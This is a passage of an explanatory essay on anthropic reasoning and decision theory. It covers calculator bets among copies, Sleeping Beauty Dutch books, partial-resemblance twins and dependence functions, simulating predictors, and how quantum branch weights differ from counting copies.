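As in the green rooms, the number of copies is the same whether or not X is true, so SIA and SSA both make you 99% sure of X, provided SSA counts all N copies as observers. But here the evidence is ordinary. Christiano thinks it plausible that we live in a universe with many copies of us, mainly because of a popular view of quantum mechanics on which every possible result of a measurement occurs. If he is right, the same problem could come up whenever a physicist measures a constant of nature.

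The calculation assumes that you care about everybody's winnings. If you care only about your own, the bet is worth −$9.01 and you refuse. It also assumes that the choices of those who read "true" are linked, and that you count the linked choices as part of what you bring about. A causal decision theorist refuses even if she cares about everyone, since her own bet adds only −$9.01 to the total. Finally, the calculation assumes that you treat uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about a coin, and that you update on your reading before you compare the options.

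It also matters that X has the same truth value for every copy. If each copy were betting on a separate coin in her own room, about half of them would read "true" however your own coin had landed, and 99% of those readings would be right. The number of copies betting with you would be no evidence about your coin, so you would refuse the bet.

One of Christiano's readers objected that this isn't evidential decision theory, because the agent seems to care about people in other possible worlds, while the theory needs a value for each outcome in one world. Another reader answered that the copies live on different planets in the same world, so their total winnings are a legitimate feature of a single outcome.

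### Using the reading twice

Christiano's diagnosis is that you use the calculator's answer twice. You use it once to raise the probability of X from 1/2 to 99%, and again when you work out how many copies have the same reading as you. Each step favours X by 99 to 1, so together they favour it by 9,801 to 1. (The driver who wanted to change his plan at an exit made a related mistake.)

He keeps the second use. If you care about everyone and the choices are linked, you have to add up what all the linked copies get, so a world where twice as many copies choose with you matters twice as much. He thinks giving this up more or less means giving up evidential decision theory.

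So he gives up the first use, though he admits this may sound wild. He argues that we usually justify updating either by counting the observers in each possible world who would see what we see, or by showing that people who don't update will make losing bets. These arguments support conclusions about which odds to accept, and perhaps about what to expect to see next, but they don't justify putting the updated probability into a sum that already covers all the copies.

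Christiano's remedy is to keep the probability of X at 1/2 and add up the results for everyone who reads "true". The total is −$4.5N, so you refuse. You accept only if the possible loss is below $99, as would a single person who was 99% sure of X. In one common sense of "believe", you therefore believe X with 99% confidence, because you would bet on it at those odds. His point is that the 99% is a result of the calculation and shouldn't be used as an input.

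One of Christiano's readers suggested ruling out only the worlds in which nobody has your reading. In a very large universe somebody reads "true" whether or not X is true, so this rules out nothing and the probability of X stays at 1/2. Christiano replied that it would make more sense to rule out the worlds that your choice doesn't affect. But these worlds add the same amount to every option, so ruling them out never changes what you choose. The reader agreed, and concluded that it was simpler not to update.

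This leaves cases where the copies want different things. Christiano imagines two copies, A and B, in separate but otherwise identical worlds, each with a button. If A presses her button, she loses $1 and B gains $2. B's button does nothing. Before they know which is which, both should press. Once A has seen the letter "A", whether she should press depends on whether she still cares about B. Christiano treats this as a question about values or identity, though he is less confident here than about the calculator. Any two people could gain by promising in advance to care about each other, and copies are unusually well placed to do so because they start out the same.

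### Could the bet be a good one?

One reader argued that you should take the bet after all. He thought your choice really does affect how many copies bet with you, and that there is nothing wrong with counting that effect.

He compared the offer with one in which all N copies bet on whatever their own calculators show. At Christiano's stakes, 99% of them would win $1 and 1% would lose $1,000, whether X was true or false. Together they would lose $9.01N, so everyone should refuse. In the original offer, only the copies who read "true" can bet. If X is true, the copies with faulty calculators cannot bet, so nobody loses. The reader called this a real improvement.

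The restriction is an improvement if X is true, but if X is false, it keeps out the 99% of copies who would have won and leaves only the losers betting. The plan is worth −$4.505N, half of −$9.01N, because half as many copies bet on average. Each bet still loses $9.01 on average.

Someone who replied to him agreed, but thought the trouble came from ignoring the copies who read "false". Their situation mirrors yours, so if you would bet on X, you should expect them to bet against it on the same terms. If you count their results as well, you get −$9.01N, so you refuse the bet. This is right if those copies can bet too, but it doesn't help when only the copies who read "true" are offered the bet.

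Another reader used such a case to argue that a computer program could learn to make the mistake by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did before receiving a reward. Suppose that many identical programs use the calculators. In each round, one of the two readings is picked at random, and only the programs that see that reading may bet. Every program's reward is the group's total winnings. When the group wins, nearly all the programs have just accepted a bet, so nearly all learn to accept. When it loses, only about one in a hundred has just accepted and learns to refuse. The programs therefore learn to take the bet, although it loses money on average.

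### Beliefs that answer to the evidence

DiGiovanni (2024, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*) argues that a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) can still update on evidence. Your calculator's reading is evidence about which world you are in, and in that world your choice is linked to many others. He sees no principled objection to taking account of both.

DiGiovanni finds it bizarre to let your decision theory determine your beliefs. A causal decision theorist can update on the calculator without getting into trouble, so if you aren't sure which theory is right, how far you update would apparently have to depend on how plausible you find each one. Your beliefs would also have to depend on what you want. A selfish copy could safely be 99% sure of X, while an altruistic copy who saw the same display would have to stay at 1/2. He can't think of another subject in which beliefs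 about the facts should depend on things like this.

DiGiovanni also gives a positive argument for updating. He treats "I" as a first-person perspective that could equally well have belonged to any of the N copies. On this view, you had a 99% chance of reading "true" if X is true and a 1% chance if it is false, so the reading is strong evidence for X. On the alternative view, you were always going to be this particular person with this particular reading. Somebody in a very large universe was bound to have that reading whether or not X is true, so you learn nothing about X from having it. DiGiovanni thinks this alternative has some merit. One critic objected that he had simply assumed his own view of "I", and he does defend it only as plausible.

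Christiano accepts using standards such as simplicity to choose the probabilities you start with. DiGiovanni asks why such standards may determine those probabilities but not how you revise them.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, turns this into a general rule about method. He imagines a friend who played a dice game at a casino without working out the odds. The friend says it seemed obvious that he should play, so he thinks he was likely to win. This is backwards, because the chance of winning is supposed to be a reason for playing. DiGiovanni thinks it is just as backwards to lower your confidence in X because you have decided you shouldn't bet on it.

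The comparison is unfair because it covers only part of Christiano's objection to updating. He begins with the intuition that the bet looks bad, but he also argues that the case for updating was about betting odds all along. To answer that argument, DiGiovanni needs his own positive argument about the first-person perspective.

The critic who complained about DiGiovanni's view of "I" also compared evidential decision theory and SIA to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red before the blue and one that adds it afterwards. Either recipe works alone, but if you follow both, you add red twice and don't get purple. DiGiovanni replied that the two aren't recipes for the same thing, since SIA is about what to believe and evidential decision theory is about what to do. He also doesn't accept that the aim is to do whatever would have been best in advance, and the critic's comparison works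 only for somebody who has that aim.

### Briggs's Dutch book

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that a person will accept one at a time, although together they are certain to lose her money. She has to know in advance which bets she will be offered and when, since anyone can lose to a bookmaker who deceives her. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, constructs one against a Sleeping Beauty who is both a thirder and an evidential decision theorist. Someone with that combination of views would pay up to 80p for the coupon.

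A bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. The letter *e* stands for a small sum that makes each bet slightly attractive to her:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | wins $(15 + 2*e*) | loses $(15 − *e*) |
| The bet at each waking | loses $(20 − *e*) | wins $(5 + *e*) |
| Number of wakings | 1 | 2 |
| Total from all the bets | loses $(5 − 3*e*) | loses $(5 − 3*e*) |

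Suppose *e* is 30 cents. On Sunday she thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so the first bet is worth:

1/2 × $15.60 − 1/2 × $14.70 = +$0.45

When she wakes up, she gives tails a probability of 2/3. She also expects that on tails she will accept on both days and win $5.30 twice, so the second bet seems to be worth:

2/3 × $10.60 − 1/3 × $19.70 = +$0.50

She accepts every bet and loses $4.10 however the coin lands. A causal thirder would refuse the second bet, because she would count only one win of $5.30 on tails and value the bet at about −$3.03. An evidential halfer would also refuse it, because she would count both wins but give tails a probability of only 1/2, which makes the bet worth −$4.55.

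The opposite combination, halfing with causal decision theory, is also open to a Dutch book, which Briggs takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Leaving out the small extra sums, Beauty's Sunday bet loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails. She is then offered a bet at each waking that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A causal halfer accepts all of these bets and loses $5 either way. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing against this argument by rejecting causal decision theory for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

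DiGiovanni answers Briggs's Dutch book by asking what Beauty can do on Sunday. She has nothing to update on yet and can see that the two kinds of bet together lose money, so if she can commit herself, she takes the Sunday bet and commits to refusing the other. This doesn't conflict with what she believes when she wakes up, because under her theory she should choose the best action open to her, and the commitment has ruled out accepting the second bet.

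If she couldn't commit herself, he thinks she should take the second bet when she wakes. By then she thinks tails is more likely than heads, and the bet looks good whether or not she took the first one. He compares her to somebody who first hears about a counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed. That person might have promised to pay if asked earlier, but nobody asked, and now they have no reason to pay.

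He is right that the Sunday bet makes no difference to whether she should take the second. If she took only the waking bets, she would lose $4.55 on average, and the Sunday bet reduces this to a certain loss of $4.10. But the waking bets cause the whole loss. Without the Sunday bet, she would still lose money over many runs of the experiment, though she would not be certain to lose on any single run.

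### A halfer who loses as well

Briggs proves that evidential halfers and causal thirders are safe from Dutch books, but Conitzer (2015) points out in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that her proof assumes Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. So even if evidential thirders can lose money as described above, it may not follow that evidential decision theorists should all be halfers.

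One of his examples has two Beauties, called White and Black, who think alike and share a bank account. There is a 1/4 chance that only White will wake, a 1/4 chance that only Black will, and a 1/2 chance that both will, in separate rooms. Each knows her own name, and neither loses her memory. Beforehand they can take a bet that wins them $22 if only one of them wakes and loses them $20 if both do, which is worth $1 on average. Anyone who wakes may then take a second bet that loses $24 if she is the only one awake and wins $9 if both are.

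Suppose White wakes up. She can rule out the case in which only Black wakes, so halfers and thirders both say that there is a 2/3 chance that both are awake. If Black will do whatever White does, accepting seems to be worth:

2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4

Black reasons in the same way when she wakes. If only one of them wakes, they win $22 and lose $24. If both wake, they lose $20 and win $18. Either way, they lose $2 overall.

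White's sum is wrong because it leaves out the case in which Black wakes alone, which she has ruled out. In that case Black reasons the same way, accepts the bet and loses $24. A plan to accept the second bet is worth 1/2 × $18 − 1/2 × $24 = −$3. A causal decision theorist also refuses it, because White's own bet is worth 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2.

White could avoid the loss by treating her choice as evidence only about people who see exactly what she sees, as the evidential halfer did with the green and red rooms. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If you watch Kim being kind to someone standing on her left, you expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Unless White has reason to think the name on her door affects how people bet, she should expect Black to choose as she does.

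DiGiovanni uses Conitzer's argument to show that giving up SIA doesn't make evidential decision theorists safe. He is right about the halfer, who still rules out worlds that don't fit what she sees, but the argument doesn't count against Christiano's remedy. If White keeps all three cases at their original probabilities and counts both women's bets, she calculates a value of −$3 and refuses the bet.

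### What each side has to accept

One of Christiano's readers asked whether somebody who stops updating on what she observes can still learn mathematics. Another reader considered this using two independent statements, Y1 and Y2, each true with probability 1/2. Half of N copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2, and every copy whose statement is true succeeds. The copies that succeed can bet that both statements are true, winning $1 if they are and losing $2 if they aren't.

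Suppose you have just proved Y1. There is now a 1/2 chance that Y2 is true as well. If it is, all N copies have a proof and win $1 each. If it isn't, only your half can bet, and they lose $2 each. If you think that everybody with a proof will choose alike, the bet breaks even:

1/2 × N × $1 − 1/2 × N/2 × $2 = 0

As a plan, however, it loses $0.25N. There is a 1/4 chance that everybody wins, and a 1/2 chance that exactly one statement is true and half the copies lose:

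1/4 × N × $1 − 1/2 × N/2 × $2 = −$0.25N

The difference lies in the case where Y1 is false and Y2 is true. Christiano's method gives the right answer only if you give this case its original probability of 1/4, even though you have just proved it impossible. The reader thought the argument was weaker here than for the calculator. It works only if you think your choice is linked to the choices of people who proved something different. If it is linked only to the choices of those who proved Y1, you can update without losing money.

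Christiano's side therefore has to separate what goes into the sum from what you would ordinarily say you know. You have a proof of Y1 and would be foolish to doubt it, but you choose as if Y1 might be false because other people's bets depend on the same reasoning. His view is easier to accept if it is about how to choose and lets you be certain of Y1. DiGiovanni himself notes that if you judge whole policies by their value in advance, the rule you use to update your beliefs makes no difference to your choices.

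He doesn't want to judge policies in this way, and one of his own readers showed how much this can cost. You want a charity to get as much money as possible. You can give it $10 or spend the $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning it $100. The ticket is a bad buy, since it raises only $1 on average. But suppose you can also arrange that, if it wins, somebody will make 1,000 copies of you in exactly your present state of mind. If you adopt this plan, SIA makes you expect to be in the world where most of these people exist:

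(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91

You now think the ticket has a 91% chance of winning, so buying it seems to be worth $91 to the charity. A commitment doesn't help this time, because buying the ticket and making the copies is the plan you would commit to. DiGiovanni finds such choices quite counterintuitive, but he thinks they are no different in kind from things evidential decision theorists already accept in cases without copies.

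Another objection is that agents who can foresee bets like these would want to commit to not updating. One reader concluded that most such agents in the universe will have stopped updating long ago, which seems odd if updating is correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents were bound by their earlier selves and that he was not. The reader asked why he shouldn't now act as if his fifteen-year-old self had made the commitment, since that self would have made it if he had known about the problem. DiGiovanni answered that failing to do so would be a mistake only from an earlier point of view, which he no longer has.

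So in the calculator case, your choice can depend on when you first heard about the bet. If you heard about it yesterday and could commit yourself, you will refuse today. If you hear about it only after your calculator shows "true", you should accept, even though you have the same evidence about X.

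## A twin who resembles you only in part

Most of the choices so far have been either certain to match or not linked at all. A relative who usually agrees with you and a predictor who is often wrong fall in between. Cooper and colleagues describe links like these with a *dependence function*, which takes your probability of acting in some way and gives the other agent's. They ask whether a causal decision theorist can still follow the ex ante policy in such cases if she has the right beliefs about who she might be.

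Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 75% of the time, whichever choice you make. Taking only the closed box is then worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and taking both is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000.

You can picture this predictor tossing a fair coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the closed box. On tails it simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The million is then there with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4 if you take one box and 1/4 if you take both, so the predictor is right 75% of the time either way.

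If you can't tell whether you are the simulation, you are in Sleeping Beauty's position, because one of you faces the boxes on heads and two of you do on tails. SIA gives you a probability of 1/3 of being the simulation. On the same assumptions as with the reliable predictor, the advantage of taking one box is:

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = about $332,667

A halfer gives herself only a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, but she takes one box too. She and the thirder disagree only if the predictor is barely better than chance. Taking one box is the better plan whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and a causal thirder switches to one box at exactly that point. A causal halfer keeps taking both boxes until accuracy reaches about 50.1%.

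### Dorothea and Theodora

The coin works because the link in Newcomb's problem is so simple. Cooper and colleagues also have a harder case. The police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin, Theodora, robbing a bank. Each can cooperate, by refusing to testify against the other, or defect. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora chooses at two separate wakings, with a drug that stops her remembering the first, and if she defects at either one, her evidence incriminates Dorothea. Dorothea cares only about her own sentence, and her utilities are:

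| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

So she gains 2 by defecting, whatever Theodora does, and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates twice.

Dorothea can randomize, cooperating with probability *p*. She thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is more indecisive, and that at each waking Theodora will cooperate with probability:

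F(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

This is 1/6 if Dorothea always defects, 1/2 if she tosses a fair coin and 5/6 if she always cooperates. Theodora makes a fresh random draw each time, so she cooperates twice with probability F(*p*)², and Dorothea's plan is worth:

2(1 − *p*) + 3F(*p*)²

Always defecting is worth 2 + 3 × (1/6)² = 25/12, or about 2.08. Always cooperating is worth 3 × (5/6)², which is also 25/12. To see whether she can do better by randomizing, we need the rate at which the value changes with *p*. The slope of F is F′(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*), so the rate is:

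6F(*p*)F′(*p*) − 2 = 24*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*) − 2

This is zero at about 0.36, which is the worst plan Dorothea could choose and is worth 1.68, and at about 0.88, which is the best and is worth 2.19. She should defect about 12% of the time because Theodora hardly responds to her last few percentage points of cooperation. Raising *p* from 0.95 to 1 directly lowers Dorothea's payoff by 0.1, but it raises Theodora's probability of cooperating only from 0.829 to 0.833, which is worth about 0.02 to Dorothea.

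### One vote in three

A causal decision theorist who is sure that she is Dorothea always defects. But she can think of Theodora as running three simulations of her at each waking and checking what the majority do. Theodora then does the same as the majority with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Most of the simulations cooperate with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so Theodora cooperates with probability:

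1/6 + 2/3 × (3*p*² − 2*p*³) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³

Theodora runs six simulations over the two wakings, so there are seven instances of Dorothea. Under SIA, Dorothea assigns a probability of 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being a simulation.

If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating loses her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates at the other waking, which has probability F(*p*), and in that case it is worth 3 to the real Dorothea. The gain is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 2/3 × F(*p*) × 3 = 4*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*), and overall cooperating is better than defecting by:

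6/7 × 4*p*(1 − *p*)F(*p*) − 1/7 × 2

This is one seventh of the rate of change we found for the plan's value, so it is zero in the same places. If Dorothea expects to cooperate with probability 0.88, she has no reason to do anything else.

The same is true if she expects to follow the worst plan, with *p* at 0.36. Always defecting is also stable, because one vote can't change the majority when the other two simulations are certain to defect. The causal rule had this weakness with exact copies too.

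### When no number of simulations will do

A finite number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's dependence function, F. When there are two actions, this is possible only if F is a polynomial that never makes the other agent certain of what to do while you are randomizing. (The one exception is an agent who always does the same thing.) Suppose F(*p*) were 4*p*(1 − *p*), so that Theodora was certain to cooperate if Dorothea tossed a fair coin and certain to defect if Dorothea always defected. If each simulation tosses a fair coin, they might all defect. Theodora would then have to defect, as she does when Dorothea always defects, so she couldn't have been certain to cooperate.

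Cooper and colleagues give a second version of the twins' story that breaks the rule in a different way. Dorothea takes a medicine that has a 20% chance of confusing her and making her choose at random. If she means to cooperate with probability *p*, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. She thinks this is also the probability that Theodora will cooperate at both wakings, so at each waking Theodora must cooperate with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1).

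The value is now 2.1 + 0.8*p*, which reaches its maximum of 2.9 at *p* = 1, so Dorothea should always try to cooperate. But a square root isn't a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's behaviour.

One remedy is to approximate it. Suppose Theodora runs *N* simulations at each waking and puts the proportion who cooperate into the square root in place of *p*. If three out of four cooperate, for example, she cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. With more simulations, this gets as close to the true function as you like. Dorothea is now one of 2*N* + 1 instances. As a simulation, she raises the chance that Theodora cooperates twice by about 0.4/*N* if she cooperates, which is worth 3 × 0.4/*N*. As herself, she loses 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, since the medicine sometimes overrules her. When *N* is large, cooperating is better by approximately:

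2*N*/(2*N* + 1) × 1.2/*N* − 1/(2*N* + 1) × 1.6 = 0.8/(2*N* + 1)

This is positive, so once *N* is large enough, the only stable plan is always to cooperate.

The method works for any continuous dependence function, in the sense that the best plans for the approximations approach best plans for the original problem. But however close the approximation gets, it can still make a poor plan look justified if the wiggles in it are chosen to do so. Adding tiny wiggles to a curve changes its height very little but creates many new places where it is level, and plans at these places can be stable.

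The other remedy is to copy F only near the plan that Dorothea expects to follow. A causal decision theorist asks what a single action would change, given her plan, so she doesn't need a model of what Theodora would do if the plan were completely different. Suppose Dorothea expects always to cooperate. One simulation at each waking is then enough. If it cooperates, Theodora cooperates with probability √0.9, or about 0.95, and if it defects, she cooperates with probability 0.53. The difference of 0.42 is the slope of the square root at *p* = 1. Dorothea has a 1/3 chance of being herself and a 2/3 chance of being a simulation. As a simulation, she gains 3 × 0.95 × 0.42 = 1.2 by cooperating, so she prefers to cooperate:

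2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 = about +0.27

A local model like this exists exactly when F is differentiable at the plan in question, meaning it has a definite slope there. If Dorothea expected to follow a different plan, she would need a different model, so the number of simulations she believes in can depend on what she expects to do.

### The slope as a weight

If only the slope matters, we can leave out the simulations and put the slope straight into Dorothea's beliefs. Cooper and colleagues call this *generalised generalised thirding*, because generalised thirding is already a name for SIA in problems of this kind. The probability of being in situation *s* is:

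P(*s*) = *ρ*(*s*) × *n*(*s*) / Σ *ρ*(*s*′) × *n*(*s*′), added up over every situation *s*′

Here *n*(*s*) is the expected number of times *s* occurs under the plan, and *ρ*(*s*) is a weight for the agent who acts in *s*. If every weight is 1, the formula is SIA.

Dorothea also needs to know what her choice does if she is Theodora. Let *τ*(C) be Theodora's probability of cooperating at a waking if Dorothea cooperates there in her place, and *τ*(D) the same probability if Dorothea defects. Dorothea may use any weight and any pair of probabilities that match F and its slope:

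*p* × *τ*(C) + (1 − *p*) × *τ*(D) = F(*p*)

*ρ* × (*τ*(C) − *τ*(D)) = F′(*p*)

At the best plan in the first version of the story, F is about 0.81 and its slope about 0.41. If Dorothea gives herself a weight of 1, these are some of the weights she can give Theodora:

| Theodora's weight | Probability of being Dorothea | Probability of being Theodora | How much cooperating raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that waking |
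|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 6/7 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1/21 | 20/21 | 0.04 |

The second row corresponds to the three simulations. A larger weight makes Dorothea more likely to be Theodora but gives her less influence if she is, and the two effects cancel. Whichever row she uses, she compares the loss of 2 from her own cooperation with the gain from changing Theodora's. That gain is 3 × 0.81 at each of two wakings, multiplied by the slope of 0.41, which also comes to 2. So she counts Theodora's choice at each waking as 0.41 of a choice of her own.

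The slope lets you count the choice of someone who only partly resembles you. An exact copy has a slope of 1, the 75% predictor has a slope of 1/2, and someone who pays no attention to anything you have in common has a slope of 0. If someone tends to do the opposite of what you do, their slope is negative and their choice counts against yours.

You need to know more than how often the two of you agree. Suppose you always cooperate and have two relatives who each cooperate nine times in ten. The first would do so whatever you did. The second would cooperate only one time in ten if you always defected, and her probability of cooperating rises linearly with yours. Both agree with you 90% of the time, but the first has a slope of 0 and the second a slope of 0.8. Theodora's slope is 1 when Dorothea tosses a fair coin and 0 when Dorothea always cooperates, even though Theodora is more likely to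 match Dorothea's choice in the second case.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence function is differentiable, a causal decision theorist with these beliefs finds a plan stable exactly when no small shift towards any one action would raise its value. The best plan is therefore always stable. The same theorem holds for the exact and local simulation models wherever they exist. These results all assume that the problem is certain to end and that agents randomize independently.

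The formula also lets you give some probability to being a person whose evidence differs from yours. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, a causal thirder who looks at her shoes knows which twin she is and defects. A twin who uses generalised generalised thirding can still cooperate, because the weights depend on how the other twin's choice varies with hers, not on what the other twin can see. She makes this choice separately for each possible observation, holding her plan for the others fixed.

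### A poisoned bottle and two boxes

No choice of weights will help if the dependence function jumps. Suppose someone gives you a bottle of wine. Drinking it is worth 1 to you if it is safe and −100 if it is poisoned, and leaving it is worth 0. The day before, a predictor worked out whether you would drink it with any probability above zero and poisoned it if so, so the best plan is never to drink.

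But if you expect to follow that plan, you also expect the wine to be safe. If you are the real agent, you would gain 1 by drinking. If you are part of the predictor, your choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink the wine. So you have a reason to drink and none to abstain, whatever the chance that you are the predictor.

Cooper and colleagues show that you can avoid this only by having strange beliefs. You could be certain that you aren't the real agent, doubt that your own decision to drink makes drinking more likely, or give some probability to facing a poisoned bottle even though this can't happen under your plan. Even if we allow such beliefs, any theory that always permitted the best plan would permit far too much, because it would have to permit every plan that randomizes in some games where the dependence function climbs in many tiny steps and is almost the same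 as an exact copy's.

Independent random draws matter as well. The next game is adapted from *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), which argues that causal decision theorists will voluntarily lose money. You can pay $1 for either of two boxes or take neither. A predictor has simulated you and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor put the $3 in a random box.

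If you and the simulation each toss your own coin to choose a box, you pick the full one half the time and gain 50 cents on average. If your coins always land the same way, any box you take is empty, so the best plan is to take neither. But if you expect the simulation to take neither, each box has an even chance of containing $3, and paying $1 for one looks worthwhile. If you are the simulation, you don't care which box the predictor fills, because the real agent won't buy either. The best plan is therefore unstable as long as you give any probability to being the real agent.

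### Might you really be part of the predictor?

If a predictor runs a copy of your mind, you should allow for the possibility that you are the copy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), tried to show that any sufficiently reliable predictor must run such a copy. He imagines that you settle Newcomb's problem by counting the letters in words connected with a childhood memory of a summer-camp counsellor catching you hiding candy bars. You could have used any other memory, so somebody who can always predict your choice must be able to predict everything else about you. Aaronson defines "you" as anything that can do that.

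One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor needs to foresee only one choice, which might depend on a small part of your brain. The reader later added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether you had heard of it and accepted it. Aaronson replied to the first point that your choice could depend on any memory you liked. That is a fair reply if the predictor is never wrong, but few people base their choices on an arbitrary memory, and a predictor who is right 75% of the time might need only a short questionnaire.

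Aaronson returned to the idea in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, and one reader asked what the simulated person finds when she opens the box. Another suggested that the predictor could end the simulation before then, since it would already know her choice. If it does, anyone who sees inside the box can conclude that she is real, but only after she has chosen.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with the prediction even if nobody runs a simulation. Perhaps what counts as you should depend only on behavior, so if something is certain to act as you do, you should treat it as an exact copy. This view is reasonable for a perfect predictor, but Theodora doesn't always act as Dorothea does. She has her own life, and nothing in the story suggests that she is counting votes.

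In Theodora's case, the probabilities look much more like bookkeeping. Theodora could run a fourth simulation at each waking and ignore it. Dorothea's probability of being herself would then fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but the same plans would be stable. In the second version, with a thousand simulations at each waking, her probability of being Dorothea would be 1/2,001, only because approximating a square root takes many draws. Since the choice of weights never affects which plans are stable, nobody could tell from her choices which probabilities she held.

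The simulations also have to be of an oddly specific kind. A predictor who could read your source code might look up your probabilities instead of running you several times to see what you did. But when Cooper and colleagues modelled the link as if the other agent applied F directly to your whole plan, the best plan stopped being stable in another version of the two-box game.

DiGiovanni's complaint in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* applies here because Cooper and colleagues openly look for beliefs that justify the ex ante policy. They meet part of the complaint by requiring that the beliefs not depend directly on what the agent wants, but they don't give Dorothea any evidence that she might be a simulation.

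If the probabilities are only bookkeeping, the causal decision theorist still has to explain why she uses the slope. F describes what Dorothea should expect Theodora to do, given what Dorothea does, and it would be the same if the twins were alike only because of their genes. Someone who thinks Dorothea has no influence on Theodora's choice will see no reason to treat that expectation as something Dorothea might cause. An evidential decision theorist can use F without this difficulty. She maximizes 2(1 − *p*) + 3F(*p*)² and gets *p* = 0.88, even if she is certain throughout that she is Dorothea.

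## Quantum branches and copies of unequal measure

Dorothea could choose what weight to give Theodora, because she could adjust Theodora's influence to match. On some theories, though, a copy's weight is a fact about the world. The best-known example comes from quantum mechanics.

Suppose you measure the spin of an electron, which can come out up or down. Physicists describe the electron beforehand by a quantum state:

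α(up) + β(down)

Here α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes. By the *Born rule*, the probability of finding up is |α|², the squared size of its amplitude, and the probability of finding down is |β|². In this example, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett applied the same mathematics to the person who looks. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains the idea with a cat that is both alive and dead, but an electron will do. An electron in the up state would make you see up, and one in the down state would make you see down. It follows from the equations that an electron in both states puts you in both states too:

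α(up, and you see up) + β(down, and you see down)

You see a definite result in each part of the state, up in one and down in the other, and the two parts soon stop affecting each other. On the Everett or many-worlds interpretation, both parts are real. Each is a *branch*, and its weight is its squared amplitude. Wallace thinks this is the only adequate way to understand current physics, though he admits that the claim is controversial.

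After the measurement but before you look at the dial, you exist in both branches and have the same evidence in each. The two of you are therefore copies in the strict sense, but one has nine times the weight of the other.

### Why counting copies fails

Counting copies gives up and down a probability of 1/2 each, and experiments show that this is wrong. If you measure ten such electrons, only 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences of results contain eight or more ups, but those 56 carry about 93% of the weight. If all the sequences were equally likely, you would expect about five ups, but physicists usually find about nine.

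The number of branches isn't well defined either. Wallace points out that a description at one scale might contain 100 branches and a finer one 10,000, and the ratio of up branches to down branches need not stay even roughly the same. He concludes that there isn't even an approximate fact about how many branches there are.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, gives three reasons why the number of branches is not well defined. The process that separates the branches picks out only an approximate way of dividing the state, and a slightly different division can have a very different number of branches. Nobody can say exactly how fine the division should be. And much branching depends on continuous quantities such as position, so it doesn't happen in separate steps. The total weight of the branches where you see the result "up" hardly changes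 with how the state is divided.

Opponents of the interpretation agree that treating all branches alike gives the wrong probabilities, and *Against Many Worlds* (2026) uses this as an objection. The philosopher Simon Saunders has revived a form of counting in which branches of equal amplitude get equal probability. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) calls this a step in the right direction but insufficient, since branches generally differ in how much of the quantum state they occupy. The paper gives them different "thicknesses" instead.

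According to the philosopher Adam Elga, if two people in the same world can't tell which of them they are, each should give the two possibilities equal credence. This principle seems obvious for ordinary copies, but Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, notes that it conflicts with the Born rule whenever the branches have unequal weights. Sebens and Carroll, cited in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), argue that credence about your own branch should follow the weights.

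Counting observers would also make the many-worlds interpretation too easy to confirm. Wilson imagines a man called Wombat who has measured a spin with two equally weighted results but hasn't looked. He doesn't know whether both results happened, as many worlds implies, or only one did. If he starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, then uses SIA and counts observers, the probability of many worlds rises to 2/3, because it has two of him and the rival theory has one. After ten such measurements it would be 1,024/1,025, whatever he saw.

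If Wombat uses branch weight as measure, the total is 1 on both theories, because splitting doesn't add any weight. The probability stays at 1/2. Sleeping Beauty can still be a thirder, because both of her wakings on tails happen in the same branch and neither takes weight from the other. (Wilson separates the cases differently. He stresses that a chance event determines how often Beauty wakes, while nothing similar happens in Wombat's case.)

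### Caring in proportion to weight

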